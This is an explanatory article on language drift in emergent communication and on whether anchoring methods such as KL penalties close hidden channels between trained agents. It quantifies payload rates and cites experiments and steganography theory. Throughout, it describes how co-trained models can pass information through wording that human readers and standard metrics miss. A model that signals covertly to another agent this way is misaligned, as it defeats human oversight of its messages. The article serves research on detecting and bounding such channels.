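# Does anchoring learned messages to human language close hidden channels?

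## How agents learn to communicate and why their language drifts

In emergent communication, a branch of machine learning, researchers train two or more artificial agents on a shared task and let them exchange messages while they learn. The messages are strings of symbols, which mean nothing at first if the agents start from random weights, but mean roughly what they do in English if the agents start as language models. In a review of the field, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, Brandizzi (2023) separates work on codes that agents invent from scratch from work that starts with a human language and tries to preserve it. Preserving it is hard because the learned messages can move away from human usage in form, word meaning or interpretation, a problem usually called language drift.

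### The sender-receiver game

Most of the experiments use some version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, in which one agent, the sender, observes something and writes a message about it, and another, the receiver, reads the message and acts. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) defines the one-turn version by its observations O, messages M, actions A and reward function R. Given an observation *o*, the sender produces a message *m* = *s*(*o*), a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the receiver responds with an action *a* = *r*(*m*). Both agents get the same reward, R(*o*, *a*), and training adjusts both networks to increase it.

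The message does not appear in the reward R. Suppose a permutation π scrambles the messages of any pair of agents that plays well, so that the new sender writes π(*s*(*o*)) and the new receiver undoes the scrambling before it acts. Every observation still leads to the same action and reward. English is one of an enormous number of codes that earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not favor it. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used this symmetry to generate sets of equally good artificial languages by shuffling which word stood for which property.

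In practice, training is less symmetrical than the algebra, because a network that starts out writing English moves only a little with each update. But starting near English doesn't pull the network back once it has moved away. Pretrained agents are also imperfect at the task, so some small departures from English will score better than English does, and training moves the agents toward those. Lu and colleagues write that the agents "have no incentive to preserve the initial language structure."

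Agents trained from scratch on reward alone, without any human language, can succeed in training with a code that generalises poorly. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) built a question-and-answer game over 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. One bot saw the object, the other knew which two attributes it had to report, and they had two rounds to talk. The pairs reached near-perfect training reward in every setting. But when each bot had 64 symbols available, the answering bot mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols unique to the object. This code worked poorly on unseen objects, where the success rate was 25.6%. Individual symbols came to stand for individual attributes only after Kottur and colleagues cut the answering bot's vocabulary to four symbols and wiped its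 memory between rounds.

Starting from human language does not prevent drift. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained negotiating agents on human dialogues, then improved them by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries outputs and makes the ones that earn reward more likely. When they updated both negotiators, the language diverged from human language. To avoid this, they updated only one and kept the other fixed.

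### Two games with a known right message

Measuring drift requires knowing what the message should have been. Two games make this possible, and most of the evidence on preventing drift comes from them or from closely related games.

The smaller game is the Lewis game in the form that Lu and colleagues used. An object has five properties with five possible values each, which gives 3,125 objects. The vocabulary has 25 words, one for each value of each property, and the experimenters fix the correct language in advance: the message for an object (*o*₁, …, *o*₅) is *o*₁, 5+*o*₂, 10+*o*₃, 15+*o*₄, 20+*o*₅. For example, the correct message for an object with values 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 is 2, 9, 11, 20, 23. The receiver has to rebuild all five values from the message. The game uses no English, and the fixed code stands in for it. There are 25! ways, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵, to assign the 25 words to the 25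 values. A suitable receiver could rebuild every object under any of these assignments, but only one of them is the language the experimenters chose.

Lu and colleagues scored agents on held-out objects in two ways. The language score is the share of message positions where the sender used the prescribed word, and the task score is the share of properties the receiver got right. Agents pretrained on correct examples began at about 65% on both. Further training on reward alone raised both scores, so in this small world drift did not make the agents lose the language they had been taught. But the task score finished above the language score, which means the sender conveyed some properties with the wrong words. A pair trained from random weights had a language score close to zero.

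The translation game is closer to real language. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained two translation networks together. The sender translates a French sentence into English, and the receiver translates that English into German without seeing the French. Human-written versions of each sentence exist in all three languages, and the sender's reward is the log-probability that the receiver assigns to the German one. The sender gets no reward for the quality of the English itself. Lee and colleagues used the human English versions only to evaluate the sender's messages, not for training.

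Both networks first learned ordinary translation from a corpus of TED talks. The game used image captions, a different kind of text, which left plenty of room to improve. The networks were recurrent, with 256 hidden units, and far smaller than any current language model. To keep the results readable, Lee and colleagues capped each English message at the length of its French source, because nothing in training pushed the sender to end a message and it tended to repeat the same token.

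### What happened to the English

Lee and colleagues scored both languages with BLEU, which counts how many of the words and short word sequences in a machine's output also appear in a human reference translation. A higher score means a closer match.

| Training on the game | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained agents) | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
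| Both agents, nothing holding the English | 12.38 | 24.51 |

With both agents free to change, German rose by about 8 BLEU points and English fell by about 15. About 6 of the 8 points of German came from the receiver alone (middle row), which adapted to captions while the English stayed unchanged. Freeing the sender as well added 2.14 points of German but lowered English by 14.80. That is a poor trade for anyone who wants to read the messages, but the reward did not include the loss of English. The extra German gain is also less certain than the English loss, since these are averages over three runs and German BLEU varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.48, against 0.67 for English.

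Lu and colleagues later ran the game again with a different training method, which passes an approximate gradient from the receiver back into the sender. Letting the sender train helped more than it had in the earlier experiment. German scores rose by 11.32 points when both agents trained and by 5.3 when the sender stayed frozen. English scores fell by 10.2 points, or by 6.0 with a cap on message length. The size of the drift evidently depends on the training method, but its direction was the same in both laboratories' experiments.

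The messages show what the reward favored. The unanchored sender used fewer distinct tokens per caption than it had before the game, 9.2 against 12.0, and it often dropped full stops and the "to" of infinitives. Lee and colleagues suggest that content words matter most for getting the German right, so the sender could drop grammar with little effect on the translation. For a French sentence about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" until it reached the length limit. The receiver still produced German for an older man looking at the table, with a black shirt in place of the jacket, although a human reader could not have learned about the man from the English.

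In the output of one trained model, "punk" had come to mean "child". The model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 development examples whose English reference contained "child". No training text linked the two words, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the agents had acquired the new meaning during the game. When the receiver was given "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", it wrote flawless German for a child sitting on a rock.

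This is co-adaptation, in which the sender and receiver adjust to each other until they share conventions that outsiders lack. Neither network has to plan this. If the sender happens to write "punk" for a child and the receiver happens to guess "Kind" (German for "child"), the reward goes up and both choices become more likely.

### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) sorts such failures into three kinds. It uses a picture game in which the sender describes a target image and the receiver has to pick it from a pair.

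Structural drift is loss of fluency and grammar, as in the string of repeated "table"s. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it as the log-probability of the message under a pretrained language model that never sees the image. (Lee and colleagues call the same thing syntactic drift.)

Semantic drift occurs when words stop matching what they literally describe, as when a model uses "punk" for "child". If the model had otherwise kept its grammar, "a punk sitting on a rock" would have passed any test of form. Detecting semantic drift requires comparing the message with the scene. Lazaridou and colleagues did this with a captioning model that scores how probable the message is given the target image.

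Pragmatic drift is a gap between how a human and the trained receiver interpret the same message. It is the hardest of the three kinds of drift to see, because the message can be grammatical and true. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues let the sender choose only among captions that people had written for the target image, which ruled out the other two kinds. In one test the sender chose "Mike has a hat", but Mike had a hat in both pictures. The human listener could only guess which picture was meant, while the trained receiver picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the phrase may have come to mean a yellow hat or to mark the image with darker pixels, but they did not establish which explanation, if either, was correct. As a proxy for pragmatic drift, they used the listener gap, which is the trained receiver's success rate minus a human's on the same messages.

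### Five anchors, and what they have to prevent

An anchor is any training method that holds learned messages close to human language. Five anchors cover most of the research. A KL penalty lowers the sender's reward as its word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the pretrained language model it started from. KL divergence measures that distance. Mixing in human-written data, which Lowe and colleagues call supervised self-play, trains the sender on human examples as well as on the game. In reranking, a frozen language model generates candidate sentences and the trained part of the sender only chooses among them. Seeded iterated learning trains a temporary copy of the sender on the game, trains the original to imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps, and repeats the cycle. Visual grounding adds a reward when a separately trained image-matching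 model can match the message to the right picture.

Researchers have judged these methods mostly by the text that comes out. Brandizzi lists the common measures of drift as BLEU, likelihood under a language model, uncertainty, cosine similarity and machine translation. These are reasonable ways to check whether a message still looks like English or still has the intended meaning, but none of them measures what else the receiver got from it.

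Suppose a sender has to describe a picture of a child on a rock. "A child is sitting on a rock" and "a child sits on a rock" are both good English and both true. If the sender uses the first when there is a dog at the edge of the picture and the second when there isn't, a receiver trained alongside it can learn to tell whether there is a dog, but a human reader can't. This example is invented, but it requires nothing beyond what "Mike has a hat" already required, and the two sentences would score about equally on every measure in the previous paragraph. The dog's presence is a payload, which is information that the receiver recovers from the message but that a competent human reader would not take the message to say.

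A message can also be terrible English without hiding anything, as a run of repeated words may be. Testing an anchor for fluency is therefore separate from testing it for hidden messages, and a method can pass the first test without anyone having tried the second. The important question for each of the five methods is whether it removes the sender's choice between two good sentences or only keeps it from writing bad ones.

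## What counts as a hidden channel and how it is measured

A hidden channel exists when the sender's wording depends on something that the overt content leaves out, and the trained receiver can use that dependence while a human reader can't. Information theory puts a number on the first half of this. Let M be the message, X its overt content, and Z a possible payload, such as whether there is a dog in the picture. Imagine a reader who knows everything that a competent person would take the message to say, and who also knows the sender's habits perfectly. The payload rate is the amount that the exact wording still adds to this reader's knowledge of Z. In symbols it is a conditional mutual information:

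I(Z; M | X) = H(Z | X) − H(Z | M, X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is the uncertainty about Z for someone who knows only the overt content. The second is the uncertainty that remains after they also see the wording.

Conditioning on X excludes ordinary inference from the measure. "A child is building a sandcastle" makes it almost certain that there is sand in the picture, but anyone can work that out, so it doesn't count as a leak. The measure should also condition on anything else the receiver has. Suppose the sender and receiver share a random key that reverses their code for half of the messages. The wording alone then carries no information about Z, but the wording and the key together carry all of it.

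The payload rate is an upper bound on how much information the hidden channel carries, because it counts every clue in the wording, including those an attentive human would notice and those the receiver never learned to use.

### Two captions and one bit

Suppose the earlier captions, "a child is sitting on a rock" and "a child sits on a rock", are equally true of every picture in a set and equally likely in ordinary English. Suppose also that half of the pictures include a dog. An honest sender chooses a caption by tossing a coin, while a signalling sender uses "is sitting" for pictures with a dog and "sits" for the rest.

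The overt content is the same either way, so it leaves one bit of uncertainty about the dog. If the receiver knows the signalling sender's code, that sender's wording reduces the uncertainty to zero, so the payload rate is 1 − 0 = 1 bit per message. The honest sender's wording leaves the uncertainty at one bit, so the payload rate is 1 − 1 = 0.

Both senders use each caption half of the time, so a person without the pictures can't tell which sender wrote a message, even after reading ten thousand of them. Someone with the pictures could notice that "is sitting" always comes with a dog, but only if they thought to check for dogs. Suppose this person checks a thousand unrelated yes-or-no properties, each present in half of the pictures. Over ten pictures, each has a 2 in 1,024 chance of matching the wording perfectly by luck, in one direction or the other. About two will, so the dog will be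 one of about three candidates. After twenty pictures, the dog will almost certainly be the only candidate left, if it was on the list.

A sender with four equally good captions for each picture can send two bits through its choice of caption, and one with 1,024 can send ten. In general, the payload rate cannot exceed H(M | X), the entropy of the wording given the overt content. If each meaning had exactly one permissible wording, H(M | X) would be zero and joint training could not create a channel.

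### Why the usual scores miss it

A language model's likelihood score depends on the words of the message. The two captions have the same likelihood by assumption, so the honest sender and the signalling sender get the same score on every message.

BLEU compares the message with a reference written by a person, so if the reference is "a child sits on a rock", the other caption gets a lower score. But each sender uses each caption half of the time, so the two senders have the same average score, as long as the people who wrote the references didn't also vary their grammar depending on whether a dog was present. Low scores on some messages would show only that the sender sometimes words things differently from the reference, as all translators do.

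Image retrieval, the test behind visual grounding, compares the message with the scene, so it can catch a sender that writes "punk" for "child". But the signalling sender passes this test too, because both captions describe the child on the rock correctly and a model trained on ordinary captions has no basis for connecting "is sitting" with dogs.

To detect the channel, a tester has to compare the wording with the payload, or compare what the trained receiver and an outsider each do after reading the message.

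### Why "closed" should mean a bound in bits

Computer security researchers met the same difficulty half a century ago. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the owner has to receive a bill and the program can encode data in it. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the form of bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" per bill, but that eliminating it would take much more. To eliminate it, he proposed letting the customer determine the bill from published prices, with the owner free to refuse the job.

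Like the bill, a caption is something people want from the sender, so they can't simply block it. Lampson's solution would correspond to having a human write the captions, which would leave the sender with nothing to do. For channels that were never meant to carry information, such as a program's effect on the machine's load, he also offered an easier option to customers who could accept some leakage, which was to limit the channel's capacity. He warned that as long as the program's effect on the load isn't zero, a suitable code will get the data through reliably, though slowly. By the same reasoning, a dependence worth 0.01 bits per caption would be invisible in any one caption, but a thousand captions could carry about ten bits.

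Later security guidance set numerical limits. The covert-channel guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of manuals from the US National Computer Security Center, reports that the Center recommended eliminating channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, slowing any that remain to 1 bit per second or less, and ignoring those below 0.1. The guide acknowledges that no specific policy justified these values, and it uses two cases to argue that the right limit depends on the secret. In the first, a system that processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops leaks 10,000 bits per second. One image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so an hour exposes 18 images, which the guide considers negligible. In the second, a system creates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for an eight-hour session. A leak of 0.1 bits per second reveals a key in less than 11 minutes, so the guide suggests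 a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate it tolerates in the first case.

A rate can also mislead because a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short message. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a noiseless channel that needs one clock tick to send its first bit, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. Its long-run capacity is zero because the average rate falls toward zero as the message gets longer, yet it sends a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. The paper proposes using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity to specify how many bits may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy.

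Security standards still follow this approach. Under the covert channel control in the catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute, organisations look for possible channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth (reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*). An optional enhancement is to reduce the bandwidth to a value the organisation chooses (Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*).

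For agents that exchange sentences, the natural unit for measuring a hidden channel is bits per message. Calling the channel closed should mean that the sender can pass at most *b* bits of payload in each message, whatever the payload is. Anyone can then multiply *b* by the number of messages and compare the result with the size of the secret. Leaking a 64-bit key takes 64 captions at one bit per caption and 6,400 at 0.01 bits.

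Such a claim needs an upper limit on H(M | X), which comes from counting or otherwise restricting the sender's choices. Experiments usually supply a lower limit instead, by showing that some receiver recovered at least a certain amount of information about some payload. A lower limit can prove that a channel is open, if it is above zero, but it can't prove that the channel is closed.

### The listener gap

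The most direct experimental measure is the listener gap between the trained receiver (the joint listener) and a human. The fullest figures come from a picture game by Lazaridou and colleagues. Both players see the same two images, but only the sender knows which is the target. The images come from Abstract Scenes, which has 10,000 clip-art pictures with about six human captions each. Lazaridou and colleagues made two test sets of 1,000 pairs, an easy one and a difficult one in which the two images are more alike. A correct choice earned a reward of 1 and a wrong choice −1.

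In 50 games on difficult image pairs, a human listener chose correctly 81% of the time when the human speaker picked one of the target's captions at random, and 97% when the speaker could see both images and pick the most helpful caption. So such captions are good enough for the task if the speaker chooses well.

Each artificial sender then trained with its own joint listener. For the test, Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements per sender, and they mixed messages from similar senders within a session so that the annotators couldn't adapt to the quirks of one. (They also tested the messages on a fixed listener, which had trained beforehand on human captions.)

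The table gives their accuracies on the difficult pairs, also converted to bits. The captioners learned only from human captions. The multi-task senders learned from captions and the game together, with a weight on the captions. The rerankers chose among sentences from a frozen captioner. The product-of-experts version scores each sentence for the task and can also include the captioner's probability for it. The noisy-channel version also uses a learned model of how a listener would react.

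| Sender | Joint listener | Human | Gap (points) | Joint (bits) | Human (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent code, reward only | 0.98 | 0.50 | +48 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Captioner, best of 20 samples | 0.78 | 0.77 | +1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Captioner, likeliest word each time | 0.77 | 0.78 | −1 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Finetuned on reward, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | +20 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Finetuned on reward, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | +10 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
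| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | +23 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | +21 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, caption weight 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | +11 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, caption weight 1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | +13 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.86 | −3 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

The bits were calculated from the accuracies that Lazaridou and colleagues measured. If the two images are equally likely to be the target and the listener's error rate is the same for both, a listener with accuracy *a* has learned 1 − H₂(*a*) bits, where H₂(*a*) = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*). Guessing (*a* = 0.5) gives zero bits, and perfect accuracy (*a* = 1) gives one.

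Assuming that errors are even can underestimate how much information a listener's choices carry. For example, a listener who is always right about one image and right 60% of the time about the other has an accuracy of 0.8, which converts to 0.28 bits, but its choices carry 0.40 bits. Since each figure in the last two columns is a minimum, the difference between them is an estimate that could be too high or too low.

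Finetuning without a KL penalty has a gap of 20 points and the first product-of-experts reranker has a gap of 11, but when converted to bits the two gaps are about equal, at 0.28 and 0.30. This is because an extra point of accuracy adds more bits near 100% than near 50%.

With 400 independent judgements, each human score also has a sampling error of roughly three to five points either way, so the gaps for the captioners and the noisy-channel reranker could easily be zero. The gaps of ten points or more are too large for sampling error to explain.

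### What a gap can and can't show

A large gap can occur without a hidden message. The emergent sender has the largest gap, but it used 100 arbitrary symbols, so its output was obviously not English. Clumsy wording alone can also produce a gap. The sender that Lazaridou and colleagues finetuned without a KL penalty produced strings like "it is camping camping", with an average log-probability of −442 under a language model, compared with about −9 for the captioners. Humans scored badly with it at least partly because they couldn't understand its messages, which its partner had learned to interpret.

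The product-of-experts reranker with caption weight 1 is harder to explain this way. Its messages had a log-probability of −8.95 under the language model, compared with −8.63 and −8.71 for the two captioners. Under a model that also saw the target image, they had −7.94, compared with −7.72 and −7.77. Their word overlap with human captions was 0.78, between the scores of the two captioners. Humans did as well with its messages as with the captioners', at 78%. But its joint listener reached 91%, while the captioners' listeners reached 77% and 78%. A tester with only the usual scores would have taken this sender for an ordinary captioner, although its receiver was getting about a third of a bit per message that people were not.

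This doesn't establish how the receiver got the extra information. Some words may have shifted in meaning, as happened with the unweighted version of the reranker, which wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. The pair may have settled on conventions like the one behind "Mike has a hat". Or the joint listener may have been better than busy annotators at picking the image that best fits a true description, which would not be a hidden channel.

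The listener gap can also understate how much information is hidden. Lazaridou and colleagues included two senders that only passed on human captions. With captions picked at random, a trained listener scored 74% and humans 81%. With captions picked by a word-overlap rule to distinguish the target, the trained listener scored 73% and humans 87%. These networks were therefore 7 to 14 points worse than people on human English. A receiver with the same weakness could make up the difference with hidden information and show a gap of zero. The raw gap therefore needs a baseline, ideally a reader that has the same abilities as the receiver but doesn't know the code.

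### A gap between comparable readers

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, include such a reader in their definition of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. They compare how much the message improves performance on a chosen task for the receiver and for a "sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

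Let Y be the right answer to the task, C whatever else the reader has to go on, and U the highest average score that a class of readers can achieve. The usable information in the message M, for that class, is the improvement that the message makes possible:

I = U(Y | C, M) − U(Y | C)

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement in score minus the sentinel's. It has the same units as the score, so if the score is accuracy, the gap is in percentage points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap, the share of the receiver's usable information that the sentinel can't access.

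In the two-caption example, suppose the task is to say whether there is a dog. Without the message, both readers are right half the time. With it, the receiver is always right and the sentinel is still right half the time, so the gap is 50 points and the normalised gap is 1.

The listener gap is close to a special case, with a human as the sentinel and the choice of picture as the task. Both listeners would be right half of the time without a message, so the gap in their accuracy equals the difference in how much the message helps them. For the multi-task sender with caption weight 0.1, the message raised the joint listener's accuracy by 44 points and the human's by 21. The gap is therefore 23 points, about half of the joint listener's gain.

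Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using their measure. First, the tester must be able to intercept the message and show it to both readers. Second, the tester must be able to observe how they respond without letting either do irreversible harm. Third, the hidden content must have an effect during the test. Picture games easily meet the first two conditions, but they would fail the third if the receiver remembered the hidden content and used it in a later task.

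The gap also depends on the sentinel, because a more capable one may work out a code that defeats a weaker one. The definition takes the best reader in each class, so the sentinel's class has to exclude readers who already have the code. If it includes a reader who happens to treat "is sitting" as a sign of a dog, the gap in the example disappears, even if no actual sentinel would think of doing so. When the sentinel is a language model, a gap of zero shows only that another machine could use the information, not that a person could.

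Every version of the measure also depends on the tester's question. If the task is to say whether there is a child in the picture, both captions help both readers equally and the gap is zero, although the message still carries its bit about the dog. The picture game has the same limitation. With two candidate images, it can register at most one bit per message, and only about which image is the target. Lazaridou and colleagues' senders could have been transmitting any amount of other information about the picture, and it would not have affected the accuracies in the table unless it helped the receivers choose.

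## KL penalties toward a pretrained language model

Putting an upper limit on the payload requires restricting the sender's choices, and a KL penalty restricts them by an amount that a tester can estimate in bits. During training the sender earns its task reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, so a larger β penalises departures from the reference more heavily. Developers of language models apply the same penalty when they train on human feedback. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes the aim there as preventing over-optimisation of the reward and keeping the output fluent. Although neither aim concerns hidden messages, the penalty also limits them under certain conditions.

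For one picture, the divergence is an average over the messages the sender might write:

KL(π || π₀) = Σ π(*m*) log [π(*m*) / π₀(*m*)]

Here π(*m*) is the sender's probability of writing message *m*, and π₀(*m*) is the reference model's. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the reference model gives each of the two captions, "is sitting" and "sits", a probability of ½. The honest sender chooses between them at random with equal probability for every picture, so its probabilities match the reference's and its KL is zero. The signalling sender chooses the caption according to whether the picture contains a dog, so it gives that caption a probability of 1. The ratio of its probability to the reference's is 1 / ½ = 2 for every message, so its KL is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The two senders had the same average scores on likelihood,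 BLEU and image retrieval. The KL penalty separates them because it compares the sender's probabilities with the reference's for each picture individually.

### Payload plus visible drift

The same separation works in general. Let π(*m*|*x*,*z*) be the probability that the sender writes *m* when the overt content is *x* and the payload is *z*. Suppose the reference model receives only the overt content, so that its probability is π₀(*m*|*x*). Finally, let π(*m*|*x*) be the sender's average over all payloads, which is what someone would find by collecting its messages with overt content *x* without knowing the payloads. Multiplying and dividing by π(*m*|*x*) inside the logarithm splits it in two:

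log [π(*m*|*x*,*z*) / π₀(*m*|*x*)] = log [π(*m*|*x*,*z*) / π(*m*|*x*)] + log [π(*m*|*x*) / π₀(*m*|*x*)]

The next step is to average both sides over the overt content, the payload and the message. The first term on the right compares how probable the message is with and without knowledge of the payload, and the average of that comparison is the definition of conditional mutual information. The second term doesn't contain *z*, so it averages to an ordinary KL divergence between the pooled messages and the reference:

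E[KL(π(*m*|*x*,*z*) || π₀(*m*|*x*))] = I(Z; M | X) + E[KL(π(*m*|*x*) || π₀(*m*|*x*))]

The left side, which the penalty multiplies by β, equals the payload rate plus the visible drift. Visible drift is the part of the sender's departure from the reference that shows up in pooled messages.

In the caption example, the signalling sender's one bit of KL is all payload. If only a tenth of the pictures include a dog and the sender keeps its code, its KL is still one bit, because it still writes one caption with certainty for each picture. But the payload rate falls to H₂(0.1) = 0.47 bits, because the receiver could already guess there was probably no dog. The other 0.53 bits are visible drift. "Is sitting" now appears in a tenth of the messages instead of half, and a person could notice that without seeing any pictures.

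### The penalty as a ceiling

Neither part of the sum can be negative, so the average KL is an upper limit on the payload rate. Experiments with a listener gap can't provide this kind of limit. It applies to any payload, including one nobody thought to test for, as long as the reference model doesn't have that payload in its input. If a trained sender's messages average 0.2 bits of KL, they pass at most 0.2 bits each about dogs, colours and everything else combined. The limit also holds when the sender and receiver share a random key, if the tester calculates the sender's probabilities given the key.

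A tester has to calculate the limit from the KL measured after training. β alone isn't enough, because a sender can reach a large KL under any penalty if the task reward is large enough. The limit is valid for any reference model π₀ that lacks the payload. A poor choice of π₀ only adds visible drift, which makes the limit higher than necessary.

Testers can't sum over every possible sentence, so they estimate the KL by sampling messages from the sender and averaging the log ratios. Suppose the sender uses the caption that matches its code 73% of the time. Each matching caption then contributes +0.55 bits and each mismatched one −0.89 bits, for a true average of 0.16 bits. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that average takes about 1,600 messages.

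An average can also hide rare, large departures. A sender that copies the reference on 999 pictures in a thousand, and departs from it by 50 bits on the last, has an average KL of 0.05 bits. A tester who samples 500 messages has a 61% chance of missing the exception. The ceiling is therefore only as reliable as the sample of situations used to estimate it, especially if the sender could behave differently in a situation that the test didn't include.

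### What pooled messages can't reveal

An observer who collects messages but doesn't know the payloads can compare only π(*m*|*x*) with π₀(*m*|*x*). This observer can detect at most the visible drift, which can be zero even when the payload is as large as ordinary language allows.

Steganography researchers treat this case as the ideal for the person hiding the message. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates Cachin's 1998 definition, under which a hiding scheme is ε-secure if the KL divergence between the distributions of ordinary texts and texts with hidden content is less than ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Cachin's definition puts the ordinary texts first, the reverse of the penalty's order, but the order doesn't matter when the divergence is zero.

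Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, calculated how much hidden information a perfectly secure scheme can carry. On a noiseless channel where ordinary symbols are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the limit per symbol is the entropy of that distribution. Requiring hidden messages to look exactly like ordinary ones therefore leaves all of that entropy available for hidden information. With two equally likely captions, the limit is one bit per message, which the signalling sender achieves when half of the pictures have dogs. The limit applies to the best possible code, and trained agents may fall well short of it.

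Harmsen and Pearlman found the same limit for a detector that flags a sequence when its symbol frequencies differ from normal. That result applies to several checks in the literature on language drift. Lee and colleagues compared the word frequencies of their senders with those of human captions, and Lu and colleagues compared both word frequencies and parts of speech. Such comparisons do reveal crude drift, such as the tendency of Lu and colleagues' unanchored sender to end its sentences with repeated full stops. But a sender can match all of these frequencies and still pair sentences with pictures according to the payload.

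### What the reference model has in its input

The ceiling holds only if the reference model has no access to the payload. Most language-model training doesn't meet this condition, because the reference is an earlier copy of the model that reads the same prompt. For example, the penalty in *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalyst research, compares the two models' probabilities for each token given the same input.

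Suppose the reference model takes the whole picture as input and has learned a quirk of human captioners, who wrote "is sitting" for 60% of the pictures with dogs and 40% of those without. A sender that copies this reference exactly has a KL of zero, but its wording still carries 1 − H₂(0.6) = 0.03 bits about the dog, which a receiver could learn to use. Strengthening the quirk would raise the KL. With this reference, the penalty measures how far the sender has moved from the reference's habits and no longer limits the payload.

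After training, a tester can recover the ceiling by scoring the same messages against a second reference that receives only the overt content, such as a model that puts a bare description into words. The hard part is deciding what belongs in that description, because anything the tester includes by mistake no longer counts as payload.

The opposite arrangement is a reference that receives neither the payload nor the overt content, such as a language model that knows what captions look like in general but not which picture this one describes. The average penalty then has three parts:

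E[KL(π(*m*|*x*,*z*) || π₀(*m*))] = I(X; M) + I(Z; M | X) + KL(π(*m*) || π₀(*m*))

The new part, I(X; M), is the information that the message openly conveys. The objective now penalizes this information at the same rate as hidden information. If the overt content identifies one of 1,024 equally likely scenes, even a sender that hides nothing is penalized for ten bits per message. It can reduce that penalty by being vague, which makes its captions less useful.

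A reference without the overt content still gives a valid but loose ceiling on the payload, and it also penalizes hidden signals in the choice of topic, which a reference that receives the overt content can miss. For example, a sender might write "a child on a rock" when there is a dog and "a child outdoors" when there isn't, even if both descriptions are always true. Someone who knows the overt content learns nothing more from the wording, so I(Z; M | X) is zero, and a reference that receives the overt content may match the sender exactly. But a person reading "a child on a rock" doesn't learn about the dog, while the trained receiver does.

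### What one hidden bit costs

A penalty discourages hidden information to a degree that depends on how much the information is worth. In the two-caption example, suppose the agents earn a reward of *r* when the receiver correctly says whether there is a dog, and suppose the receiver already knows the code. Let *q* be the sender's fidelity, the probability that it writes the caption that matches the code. The visible drift is zero by symmetry, so all of the KL is payload. Measured in nats, the sender's expected reward minus the penalty is

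*r* *q* − β [ln 2 + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)]

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)] = *r*/β, or

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*/β))

| *r*/β | Fidelity *q* | Payload (bits per message) | Messages needed for a 64-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 | about 36,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.16 | about 400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.999 | about 64 |

The last column divides 64 by the payload, so it assumes ideal coding. When *r*/β is small, the payload is roughly proportional to (*r*/β)², so doubling β cuts the leak to about a quarter, but no finite β brings it to zero. The same pattern holds when the sender has many sentences to choose from. Its best policy against a given receiver is to multiply the reference's probability for each sentence by e^(reward/β) and rescale the results to sum to one. The resulting distribution matches the reference only if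 every sentence the reference might produce earns the same reward.

When the sender has more sentences to choose from, a large reward can outweigh the KL penalty for sending many bits at once. Suppose the sender has 1,024 equally likely captions and the agents earn *r* only if the receiver identifies the correct one of 1,024 payloads. At *r*/β = 10, the sender's best policy passes about 9.3 bits per message.

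The result depends on the type of reward. Suppose the dog game used the same kind of reward as the translation game. The receiver would state a probability for each answer, and both agents would receive the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Once the receiver is well trained, each nat of payload raises the average reward by one nat and the penalty by β nats. The sender therefore does best to use its code every time if β is below one, and to toss a coin if β is above one. A heavy enough penalty would close the channel completely in this idealised game, provided that training found the best policy. The same penalty would discourage any visible drift that raised the reward by less than it raised the penalty, including useful changes such as learning the vocabulary of image captions.

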